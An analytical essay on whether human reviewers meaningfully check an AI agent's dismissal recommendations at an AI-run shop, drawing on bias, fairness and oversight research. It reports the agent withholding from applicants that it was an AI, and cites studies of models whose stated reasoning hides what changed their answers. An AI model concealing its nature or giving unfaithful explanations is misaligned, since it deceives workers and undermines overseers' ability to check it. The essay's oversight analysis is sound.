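A reviewer who says "I would have done the same" has usually read the recommendation first. Sterz and colleagues warn that a system's output anchors people's judgment and makes them selectively aware of information that agrees with it. For example, a judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant is more likely to find the defendant risky. Reviewers could instead form their own opinion of the case before they see the output. Their agreement would then be more informative, although reviewers who rely on a file the agent compiled could still independently reach the same wrong conclusion.

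### The case for trusting a familiar decision

An AI's decision can reasonably be reassuring when it looks like a human manager's. Employers already let human managers make such decisions, often with a brief look from HR, and it seems arbitrary to demand far more of software that reaches the same result.

Reviewers also know such cases well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that they are usually either experts in the field, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. Someone who has handled 50 dismissals has a good sense of whether a new one is reasonable, even without technical knowledge. Reviewers would immediately see a problem with an order for 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, or a proposal to dismiss an assistant for wearing green shoes.

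A reviewer who refuses only bizarre proposals can still prevent many bad decisions. Suppose that 12 of the 20 bad proposals are bizarre and the other 8 look like decisions a manager would make. Reviewer C refuses every bizarre proposal and approves the rest. C never blocks a sound decision, and the bad share of approved decisions falls from 10% to 4.3%. Suppose also that Reviewer A stops all 12 bizarre proposals and 4 of the 8 ordinary-looking ones.

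| Reviewer | Bizarre bad proposals stopped (of 12) | Ordinary-looking bad proposals stopped (of 8) | Sound proposals stopped (of 180) | Bad decisions among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 9 | 4 of 175 (2.3%) |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| C | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 of 188 (4.3%) |

Reviewer C's overall catch rate of 60% is useful to the business, but C gives a worker facing an ordinary-looking dismissal on false grounds no more protection than B does. A catches 80% of bad decisions overall but only 50% of such cases, which account for all four of A's mistakes. Catch rates therefore need to be calculated separately for each kind of decision.

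Andon Labs refused to hire Luna's choice of replacement, so its staff do not approve everything. This rules out B but fits A and C equally well. The candidate had missed an interview and nobody could reach a reference, so the staff could see the problem without looking beyond the recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, pieces of information that point to a risk, and lists poor interfaces, too little time and lack of training among the reasons people miss them. With the eggs, the cue is in the order, but when a dismissal is unfair because three colleagues were late just as often, the cue is in the colleagues' records. A reviewer who finds the proposed dismissal familiar has little reason to open those records.

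The argument about double standards is harder to answer. If an agent's decisions are on average as good as a competent manager's, perhaps workers have no special complaint. But showing this would take evidence from many of the agent's decisions, and the reviewer's approval would add nothing to that evidence. A company that tells its workers a human protects them from the AI's mistakes is also promising that the reviewer will catch some of those mistakes.

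### How often human managers get dismissals wrong

Knowing that a human manager would have made the same decision is also reassuring only to the extent that human managers decide well. American labor arbitration gives some idea of how well managers' dismissals hold up under outside review. Union contracts commonly allow dismissal only for "just cause" and let the union take a disputed case to a neutral arbitrator, who can uphold the dismissal, reverse it or substitute a lighter penalty. Rushin (2021), in *Police Arbitration*, examined 624 awards on police discipline from 2006 to 2020. Arbitrators reduced or overturned the discipline in 52% of all the cases and ordered the department to take the officer back in 46% of the dismissal cases. Studies of other occupations also tend to find that arbitrators uphold only about half of the dismissals that reach them.

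Dismissals that reach arbitration are not typical, so this does not mean that half of all dismissals are wrong. Most dismissed workers in the US have no union and never see an arbitrator. Where there is a union, it drops weak cases, and employers settle the ones they expect to lose. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein showed that this kind of sorting can push the remaining results toward an even split, almost regardless of how many of the underlying decisions were good. Police officers are also unusual employees, with strong unions and detailed procedural rights.

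At best, the figures give a minimum rate of unjustified dismissals. If a group of employers dismissed 1,000 people, 50 of the cases went to arbitration and the arbitrators reversed 23, then at least 2.3% of the dismissals were unjustified. The rate could be higher, because no arbitrator examined the other 950 cases. Even the minimum depends on the arbitrators being right and on the just-cause standard, which does not bind most California shops.

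The grounds for reversal are more useful than the rate. Rushin found that arbitrators most often thought the penalty was excessive for the offense or compared with what other officers had received. They cited insufficient evidence and faulty procedure less often. The experienced superiors who imposed these dismissals presumably thought them reasonable. Some looked different at the hearing, probably because an arbitrator hears both sides and can compare the case with earlier ones.

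### The right result for the wrong reason

A dismissal that looks ordinary can also rest on a false record. The Conversation describes how automated systems dismissed a worker named Diallo because a previous manager had not renewed Diallo's contract on a new computer system. Diallo's managers lacked epistemic access, since they couldn't explain the dismissal, and causal power, since they couldn't overrule it. Anyone who saw only the result would have seen a worker leave at the end of a contract, which is common.

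The article blames this on the lack of AI, since the old system had no knowledge of human resources and could not detect that something was odd. That is a fair point in favor of agents like Luna. A language model that could read the manager's emails might have flagged that a person who was still working had no contract. It could just as easily have written a clear, polite memo explaining that the contract had expired, which would have made the mistake harder to notice.

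In a disputed case from 2022, Amazon dismissed an employee, Cusick, in the weeks after workers at a New York warehouse voted for a union. Fortune (2022) reports that Cusick lost access to the company's internal system without notice on May 2 and learned of the dismissal by phoning the next day. A letter then gave the reason as "voluntary resignation due to job abandonment". Cusick thought Amazon's automated human resources system might have made an arbitrary decision. Amazon replied that Cusick had not come to work after an approved leave ended in late April, even though its staff had contacted Cusick and extended the leave.

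Any manager would consider dismissing somebody who stopped coming to work. The decision is sound only if the employee's leave had ended and the company had told them so. A reviewer could probably check both in a few minutes by looking at the leave approval and the messages, but may not if the words "job abandonment" bring to mind the last employee who disappeared.

### Biases that pass for judgment

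Language models learn from text that people wrote, including many human judgments about who makes a good employee. Developers then train them further to behave as the company wants, which can weaken, preserve or reverse a bias. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names suggesting a sex and a race. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

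In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt contained realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favored Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Models don't always reproduce familiar human prejudices, so a reviewer who watches only for discrimination against Black candidates or women could miss bias in the other direction, which can also be illegal.

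Bias in pay follows a more traditional pattern. Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found little sign of bias when models answered general knowledge questions on behalf of different kinds of users. When the same models advised users on what salary to ask for, the advice differed markedly by the user's sex and other traits. Bias may not be why Luna paid the women it hired a lower rate, but a reviewer has good reason to compare offers whenever a model sets wages.

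Most of this work concerns hiring, and evidence on dismissals is thinner, but the size of the effects still indicates what a reviewer could notice. A company would need roughly 4,400 decisions for each group to reliably detect a gap of three percentage points when about half of all candidates succeed. A reviewer cannot detect such a gap from a single case, because each rejected résumé has some weakness that explains the rejection, and each employee dismissed for lateness really was late.

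Some AI biases have no close human equivalent. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models favor résumés they wrote over those written by people or by other models. In their simulations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. No sensible manager would choose a candidate for that reason, but the shortlist would look normal. A reviewer who finds a decision familiar can therefore rule out a bizarre result, but cannot tell whether it was made for a sound reason.

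### One model in many workplaces

A manager with an odd prejudice affects the people in one office, and a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. Suppose that ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten instead use the same model, which also has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the applicant and makes the same decision every time, the chance is 20%.

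*Mobley v. Workday* raises a similar problem. *From Hire to Fire* recounts that a man over 40 submitted more than 100 applications through systems powered by Workday and was rejected each time. He alleges that the screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. The court let the claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which is not a finding that the tools discriminate. Even if he is right, a reviewer at any one of those employers would have seen only a single rejected applicant, which is a routine personnel decision.

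The same problem could arise with dismissals if thousands of shops used one model as their manager. A slight tendency to treat childcare absences as unreliability would produce a few defensible dismissals at each shop. Local reviewers could agree with every decision they saw, and only someone who compared decisions across employers would see the pattern.

### Replaying the dismissal on other models

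TechFeed reports that Andon Labs tested whether Luna's decision was peculiar to one model by replaying the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs concluded that the most advanced models would generally make the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones would hesitate.

Three runs per model are not many. A model that recommended dismissal 80% of the time would have about an even chance of doing so in all three, and Terra's three refusals are statistically compatible with a tendency to dismiss in as many as 63% of runs. GPT-4o's dismissal rate of 20% implies at least five attempts. Repeating a run also measures only consistency, because a model can misread the handbook the same way each time.

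Agreement between different models looks like stronger evidence. Suppose again that each recommendation multiplies the odds that the worker deserves dismissal by four, and that each refusal divides them by four. Four models consistently favored dismissal and Terra opposed it. The other two presumably gave mixed answers, so this calculation ignores them. If the models' errors were independent, even odds would become 64 to 1 in favor of dismissal, or over 98% confidence. If the four models in favor merely shared one opinion, their agreement would be little more evidence than a single recommendation, which alone would raise confidence to 80%.

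The second figure is probably nearer the truth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so agreement among the strongest models is weaker evidence than it appears.

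All the models were also given the same scenario. If the replays included the staff's account of earlier warnings and their question about whether the worker was a good fit, every model was nudged the same way. Adding more models can't correct an error in the material they share. If there is a 10% chance that the file is wrong in a way that makes an undeserved dismissal look justified, that chance is still at least 10% after seven models, or 700, have agreed. Seven human managers with the same file would have the same problem, though one of them might phone the worker to check the facts.

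An employer could also get almost any majority it wanted by choosing which models to consult. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports a separate test by Andon Labs, in which models faced trade-offs between employees and the business. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, sided with the employees 63% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. Petersson has warned that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless" and to follow goals. If so, changes in training may lead future models to agree on dismissals more often, even when workers behave the same way.

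The replay shows that Luna's verdict was not peculiar to one model, which a company would want to know before trusting an agent with such decisions. But it adds little to Luna's own recommendation as evidence that the dismissal was right. Terra's refusals might have been more useful to a reviewer than the agreement, because they could have led the reviewer to something worth checking, such as whether anyone had a copy of the written warning. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs did not explain why Terra refused.

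## How do reviewers judge whether a decision is ethical?

Two reviewers can read the same complete and accurate file and still disagree about whether to approve a dismissal. Under Petersson's rule, Andon Labs intervenes if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision, but none of the coverage explains what the company means by "unethical". The definition matters because California law forbids few dismissals, so most of a worker's protection has to come from the reviewer's ethical judgment.

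### Why the law rarely stops a dismissal

Employment in California is "at will" by default. Under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, either side can end a job with no fixed term by giving notice, and the employer doesn't need a good reason. Muniz (2017), in *What's Legal?*, writes that American employers can usually dismiss people at any time and for any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise illegal. For example, an employer could normally dismiss an assistant lawfully for wearing green shoes, even though the reason is absurd.

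The exceptions mostly concern motive. An employer may not dismiss somebody because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait, or in retaliation for using a legal right. It also may not punish a worker for refusing to break the law. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's supreme court let a former oil company employee sue after he said the company had fired him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices.

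Rhodes (2019), in *Worker Fired for Being One Minute Late Advances FMLA Claim*, describes a case that a legal review could catch. A tax office in Florida gave employees a point each time they were late and dismissed a clerk who came back from a break one minute late. The clerk had earlier taken family and medical leave, which federal law protects, and a court allowed the claims to go to trial. Dismissing someone for being a minute late is harsh, but the possible link to the leave made it a legal problem. At Andon Market, the equivalent question is why the worker kept arriving late. If the cause was an illness or a disability, California law might have protected some of those absences. No report gives the worker's explanation.

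A contract can also limit an employer's freedom to dismiss workers. California courts sometimes treat a company's written policies as an implied promise to dismiss people only for good cause, though a worker with a few months' service would struggle to prove one. The reports don't mention whether Luna's handbook stated that employment was at will. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's workers have full legal protection as employees of Andon Labs. That helps them with wages but gives them little security against dismissal.

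To judge whether a dismissal is ethical, a reviewer has to look beyond the law. The reviewer can ask whether the worker deserves to lose the job, whether the company reached the decision fairly, whether its stated reason is real and proper, and whether software should make such decisions at all. The answers can differ, as when a shop owner dismisses a thief after learning that she is pregnant. The owner may have reached a deserved result for an illegal reason.

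### Does the worker deserve to lose the job?

Most reviewers probably start by asking whether the decision was justified, and Andon Labs answered that question by calling the firing "warranted". Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, also considers the decision defensible on the published facts but criticizes the delay.

A model attendance policy from SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, offers a rough comparison. It gives one point for arriving up to 14 minutes late and three points for arriving between 15 minutes and two hours late. Within a year, 10 points lead to a verbal warning, 15 to a written warning, and 20 to termination. The worker at Andon Market was late 17 times, once by 68 minutes. If the other 16 arrivals were each less than 15 minutes late, the total is 19 points, one short of termination. If any of the 16 was at least 15 minutes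 late, the total is at least 21.

The published accounts don't give the length of each delay. Andon Labs' post, which Barmann quotes, describes a store left "closed for hours", so several were probably long. By this standard, the delays most likely justified firing the worker, but the reviewer would need the arrival times to be sure.

Small errors in the count would matter little. In an American arbitration over a dismissal at Firestone Building Products, the arbitrator upheld the dismissal even though the employer had miscounted the worker's absences, because the worker had many more undisputed absences than the attendance program required. The worker at Andon Market would probably have passed the handbook's threshold for a warning even if several entries were wrong.

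It is less clear whether those arrivals were "unexcused". A worker who heard Luna's usual "no worries" could reasonably think Luna had excused the lateness. According to LobsterBlog, a newsletter apparently written by an AI agent, Luna and Mona also approved seven leave requests that came with less than 48 hours' notice and left a shop closed. Asking for a day off is more considerate than arriving an hour late, but these approvals make it harder to argue that an unexpected closure was intolerable in itself.

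It is also rare for only one penalty to be deserved. A reviewer could think that the worker deserved either dismissal or the final warning that Luna offered as an alternative. The reasons for the lateness and the worker's response to earlier warnings would help the reviewer choose.

### What makes a procedure fair

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal set out the most widely used criteria in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980). They describe how people judge whether a procedure is fair, apart from its result. The last column below applies them to a dismissal.

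| Criterion | What it requires | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for different people and at different times | How the company treated others who broke the rule |
| Lack of bias | No influence from the decision-maker's self-interest or prejudices | Who gains from the dismissal |
| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion | Whether an independent record confirms the misconduct |
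| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a wrong decision | Whether the worker can appeal, and to whom |
| Representation | Attention to the concerns of the people affected | Whether anybody heard the worker before deciding |
| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards, such as those against deception | What the company told the worker and how it gathered evidence |

In *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), Lind, Greenberg and colleagues surveyed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. How fairly people felt they were treated at termination was one of the strongest predictors of whether they made a wrongful termination claim. Brockner (2006), in *Why It's So Hard to Be Fair*, reports that 17% of those who thought the process very unfair made a claim, compared with 1% of those who thought it very fair. Some of that gap may exist because a person who has decided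 to sue is likely to remember the last meeting less kindly. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples and found that, in many other settings too, a bad outcome upsets people less when they think the procedure was fair.

Workers can feel fairly treated even when they aren't, though. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had students work toward goals that an experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and the rest not at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. An employer could therefore make a dismissal feel fairer with a sympathetic conversation after the decision is final. A reviewer should check whether the company heard the worker while the decision could still change, because a lack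 of complaints doesn't prove that it did.

### The procedure at Andon Market

A warning is meant to give an employee a chance to improve. If the staff gave the worker a written warning while Luna let every late arrival pass, as Goryachev describes, the worker was getting conflicting messages from two bosses. *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Luna once told the worker not to worry too much about being late. If Luna wrote this after the staff's warning, it weakened the warning considerably, but no report gives the dates.

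Months of forgiveness raise a problem of consistency over time. American labor arbitrators commonly hold that an employer who has stopped enforcing a rule must tell employees before enforcing it again. Otherwise people could lose their jobs for conduct their manager accepted the week before. That principle binds only employers with suitable contracts, but the reason for it applies equally to Andon Market. A clear policy means little if the manager's daily behavior suggests that staff can ignore it. None of the accounts mention whether the worker ever received the handbook.

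Leniency can be unfair even when it seems kind. LobsterBlog quotes Luna's later comment on letting an employee work every day in May to save for a car: "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." The same applies to the attendance rule, where a warning in the first month would have been less pleasant for the worker than "no worries" but might have saved their job.

Equal treatment is harder to assess. If the dismissed worker's 17 late arrivals all fall within the 27 that Andon Labs counted at its two shops, everyone else was late only ten times in total, which would be a good reason to treat this worker differently. But it would not explain why nobody else got a warning if another employee had also been late three times in a month. To judge this, a reviewer would need a list of late arrivals by employee and month, with the company's response to each. Andon Labs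 presumably has the data, but the coverage doesn't include such a list.

It is also unclear whether anyone heard the worker's side. The staff's earlier conversations about performance gave the worker some opportunity to explain, but the final one came only after Andon Labs had approved the dismissal. No report describes a meeting where the worker learned that dismissal was likely and could respond, or an appeal afterwards. These steps may still have happened, since none of the reports quote the worker, who would know.

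Hearing someone out is useful only if the listener can act on what they say. *From Hire to Fire* recounts that in 2021 an automated system deactivated an Amazon Flex delivery driver after years of high performance, and that the driver's complaints got only generic, automated replies. Andon Market's workers were better off because they could talk to human employers, but the people they would appeal to had probably prompted and approved the dismissal.

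### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A fair procedure can still hide a bad reason. A reviewer can check for this by asking whether the company would also dismiss a different employee with the same record. The part-time colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires called the dismissed worker "a really strange person to work with". Strangeness is probably a lawful reason for dismissal in California, unless it is a sign of a disability or a proxy for another protected trait, but it isn't among the reasons Luna listed. If a more likable employee would have kept the job after 17 late arrivals, lateness wasn't the whole reason. Nothing suggests that Andon Labs staff shared the colleague's opinion.

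A language model's reasons are especially hard to learn from its explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, Luna's list gives reasons that could support the dismissal, but a reviewer can't tell from it which of them produced the recommendation, or whether the staff's question did.

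According to LobsterBlog, TIME reported that Luna agreed to a dismissal only after a manager made clear that this was the desired outcome. Other accounts quote a softer message, about whether the worker was the right fit. In either case, the reasons that matter most ethically are those of the people who approved the dismissal, since they had the power to refuse. They cited the worker's conduct, but their company also had a research interest in the dismissal. The reviewer's written approval should therefore state the reviewer's own reasons and disclose any interest in the result, instead of adopting the agent's list of reasons.

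### Should a machine decide this at all?

A reviewer could think a dismissal deserved, fair and honestly motivated, and still object that software proposed it. The objection is usually about responsibility. A manager who dismisses somebody has to face that person and may later have to defend the decision, while an agent loses nothing if it is wrong. Goryachev describes this as a company delegating authority to an agent while accountability stays with a person. The opposing argument is that an agent has no friends or grudges among the staff and doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, so workers with a spiteful manager might prefer it.

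Ynetnews reports that people working for Luna described having an algorithmic boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting", but the colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had. According to The Next Web, Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it thought doing so would deter good candidates. Applicants who don't know their manager will be an AI can't agree to work for one. Under Leventhal's criteria, hiring them this way would be unethical even if every later decision were fair. No report indicates when the dismissed worker found out that Luna was an AI.

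The reviewer of a single dismissal is badly placed to act on this objection. Andon Labs decided before the shop opened that an AI would manage it, and an employee who refused every dismissal because an AI had recommended it would be rejecting the whole project. A company should settle this question when it chooses which jobs to give to an agent, and should ask the people who will work under the agent. The reviewer can still make sure that a person has judged the case and not just approved the AI's recommendation.

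### How people rate the same decision from a person and a machine

Researchers have tested whether people consider a personnel decision less fair when a machine makes it. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, Lee (2018) showed participants identical management decisions attributed to either a manager or an algorithm. Participants rated the two about equally fair for assigning and scheduling work. For hiring and evaluating workers, they rated the algorithm less fair and trusted it less.

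*When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) offers one explanation. In four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a larger one with 1,654 people in an organization, people thought an algorithm used less accurate information than a human who made the identical decision. They assumed it would miss context and qualities that are hard to measure. This belief may be less common now that language models can read messages and discuss circumstances, and Luna could consider more kinds of evidence than the scoring systems people had in mind in 2020.

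The result of the decision also affects these ratings. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI decisions in six areas of personnel management. People generally felt that humans treated them more respectfully, but on some measures they preferred a favorable decision from an AI to an unfavorable one from a human. In ten studies of companies' decisions about customers, Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found that people were less pleased by an acceptance from an algorithm than by one from a human, but that the difference was smaller for rejections.

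*Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the question of review. Across four studies, participants playing job applicants rated hiring by an algorithm alone as less fair than hiring by a human, with or without an algorithm's help. This held whether or not they got the job. Involving a human therefore makes a hiring procedure seem fairer, and a company could gain that benefit by announcing a review, even if its staff did it carelessly.

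Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a decision, usually about hiring, and a real dismissal could provoke a much stronger reaction. The results can help an employer predict how workers will respond to an AI manager, but a reviewer can't use them to decide whether a particular worker deserves to lose the job.

### How far should a reviewer defer?

Even with good criteria, one reviewer may regard lateness as trivial and another may find it unforgivable. British employment law limits the influence of such personal views. When an employee claims unfair dismissal, a tribunal must decide whether the employer acted reasonably in treating its reason as sufficient for dismissal. In *Iceland Frozen Foods v. Jones* (1982), the Employment Appeal Tribunal explained that there is often a range of reasonable responses to the same conduct. One reasonable employer might dismiss the employee while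 another might give a warning. A tribunal asks whether the dismissal falls within that range and must not substitute its own view of what the employer should have done.

Reasonableness also covers how the employer reached its decision. Under *British Home Stores v. Burchell* (1978), an employer who dismisses somebody for misconduct should honestly believe that the misconduct happened, have reasonable grounds for that belief and have carried out a reasonable investigation. Petersson's comment that a human boss would have acted sooner addresses only whether the penalty was within the range. A British tribunal would also ask about the warning and whether the company had heard the worker's side. The worker would probably never have reached a tribunal, since in August 2026 an ordinary claim generally required two years' service.

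The test's main merit is that it restrains reviewers. A manager usually knows the workplace better than an outsider does, and employers need to be able to predict which decisions will stand. California courts take a similar approach in the minority of cases where a contract requires good cause for dismissal. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the state's supreme court held that the jury should decide whether the employer reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith, not whether the employee had committed the misconduct. The employer must also have conducted an appropriate investigation in which the employee could respond.

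Critics think the British test defers too much. In *Justice in Dismissal* (1992), the legal scholar Hugh Collins objected that it leads tribunals to accept harsh dismissals because some employers they regard as reasonable are harsh. In *Haddon v. Van den Bergh Foods* (1999), for example, a company dismissed an employee who drank alcohol at a ceremony where he received a long-service award and did not return for the end of his shift. The first tribunal found the dismissal fair. The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed that decision and criticized the range test for protecting almost any decision that wasn't perverse. The Court of Appeal restored the test the following year, in *Foley v. Post Office*.

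Deference makes much less sense when a company's own reviewer is judging an AI's proposal. A tribunal can defer to an employer because the employer has already made a judgment and must answer for it. If the reviewer also approves whatever a reasonable employer might do, no person has decided that this worker should lose this job. A later tribunal would then defer to a judgment that nobody at the company had made, and in California there would usually be no later tribunal.

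An agent can also change how often people lose their jobs while every decision stays within the range. Suppose 100 employees commit offenses for which half of reasonable managers would dismiss them and half would give a final warning. About 50 would lose their jobs if each had a different manager, but all 100 would if a single agent managed them and always chose dismissal. A reviewer who applied the range test would approve every dismissal. If more companies used such agents, dismissal could become the normal response, and the range would shift.

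Asking reviewers to decide each case afresh would bring back the differences in taste that the British test is meant to control. It would also leave a worker unprotected whenever the reviewer's first instinct matched the agent's. An employer can reduce both problems by requiring the reviewer to answer specific questions before giving an opinion: when the company warned the worker, what happened to others who broke the same rule, and what the worker said in response. The reviewer should then choose the penalty personally and explain why a milder one would not be enough.

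## How often do human reviewers catch a bad recommendation?

Good criteria help a worker only if the reviewer notices when a recommendation fails to meet them. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers stop a bad dismissal. The closest evidence comes from experiments on hiring and document checking, and from records of people approving software commands and insurance decisions. In two experiments where the researchers knew which AI outputs were bad, people caught between 14% and 44% of them, though mostly under worse conditions than a reviewer with a single case would face.

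### Choosing applicants with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans recruited online to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on what real language models did with similar résumés.

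Participants showed no significant racial preference without an AI but largely adopted the preference of a biased one, as these results for the better-paid occupations show.

| AI's advice | Recommendations favoring White candidates | Participants' selections favoring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
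| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted severe bias only slightly. Even when the AI recommended nobody of one race, about nine in ten selections still followed its bias. HR Dive quotes Wilson as saying that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious, which overstates how much they resisted. People who rated the advice as poor still followed it to a considerable extent, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

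However, the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch a bad recommendation. The four main candidates were about equally good, so no single recommendation was wrong, and a participant with no preference lost nothing by accepting the AI's. The fault was in the pattern across many choices. The experiment is therefore a good model of a biased agent whose every decision looks defensible, but it is weak evidence of whether people would accept a recommendation that the file contradicts.

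Professionals followed an AI much less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants, real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

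The warning made no difference. Participants were as likely to take advice from the generic AI as from the fair one, but they didn't take much from either. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice.

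The AI's bias still affected the results. Participants who decided alone somewhat favored women, those with the fair AI favored neither sex, and those with the generic AI favored men. A reviewer can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias, because rejections protect the people the AI disfavors only if they target its biased recommendations. Many of the participants' rejections instead reflected their own preferences, such as for applicants of their own nationality.

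The two studies' results probably differ so much because of their applicants. Wilson's applicants were nearly tied, so the recommendation could settle the choice. Gaudeul's differed in age, income, education and interview score, which gave participants their own reasons to prefer one over another. Reviewing a dismissal for lateness is like Gaudeul's study if the reviewer knows the worker, and like Wilson's if the reviewer knows only what the agent wrote.

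### When the AI has a job title

Luna has a name and a manager's job, which may affect how carefully people check its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with human resources and finance managers in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. The researchers were from Boston University and the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. They gave managers 20 minutes to check five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same for all three groups, but one group was told that an AI tool had drafted them, another that ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them, had done so, and the third that a human subordinate called Alex had written them.

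The analysis covered 813 managers and measured their accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of real errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and the group told about an AI tool averaged 0.48. If the two shares were equal, these managers would have missed about half the errors, and about half their flags would have been false alarms. They reviewed such documents as part of their jobs and knew that their task was to check them.

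Calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on average, but it did among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts. In an initial survey, 23% of managers reported that their companies did this. In this group, the label lowered accuracy by about 7 points from 0.44. It also raised the share who asked for a further review from 50% to about 72%, even though unnecessary requests cost them money. These managers assigned 9 percentage points less accountability for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They didn't react this way to the human employee.

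BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but omits that the March draft of the paper found a decline only among managers at certain companies. If 23% of the managers who finished the experiment worked at such companies, this subgroup had only about 60 managers in each condition, so the result needs repeating. It is still a concern for Andon Labs, whose staff work with AI agents that hold job titles. Managers who checked less carefully also asked more often for somebody else to check, which doesn't help when the reviewer is the last person to see the decision.

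### Records from approval queues

Far more data exists on human approvals for coding agents than for AI managers. Before making its automated check the default, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

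The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only six of the commands that the testers refused got past it, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. But the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous, and the testers' low catch rate is a worrying sign for subtler cases.

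Experienced users of AI agents rely less on approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns instead of 5%. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise work that is easy to undo, and only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its wider business appeared irreversible. It wouldn't work for a dismissal, because the worker would already have lost the job by the time anyone stepped in.

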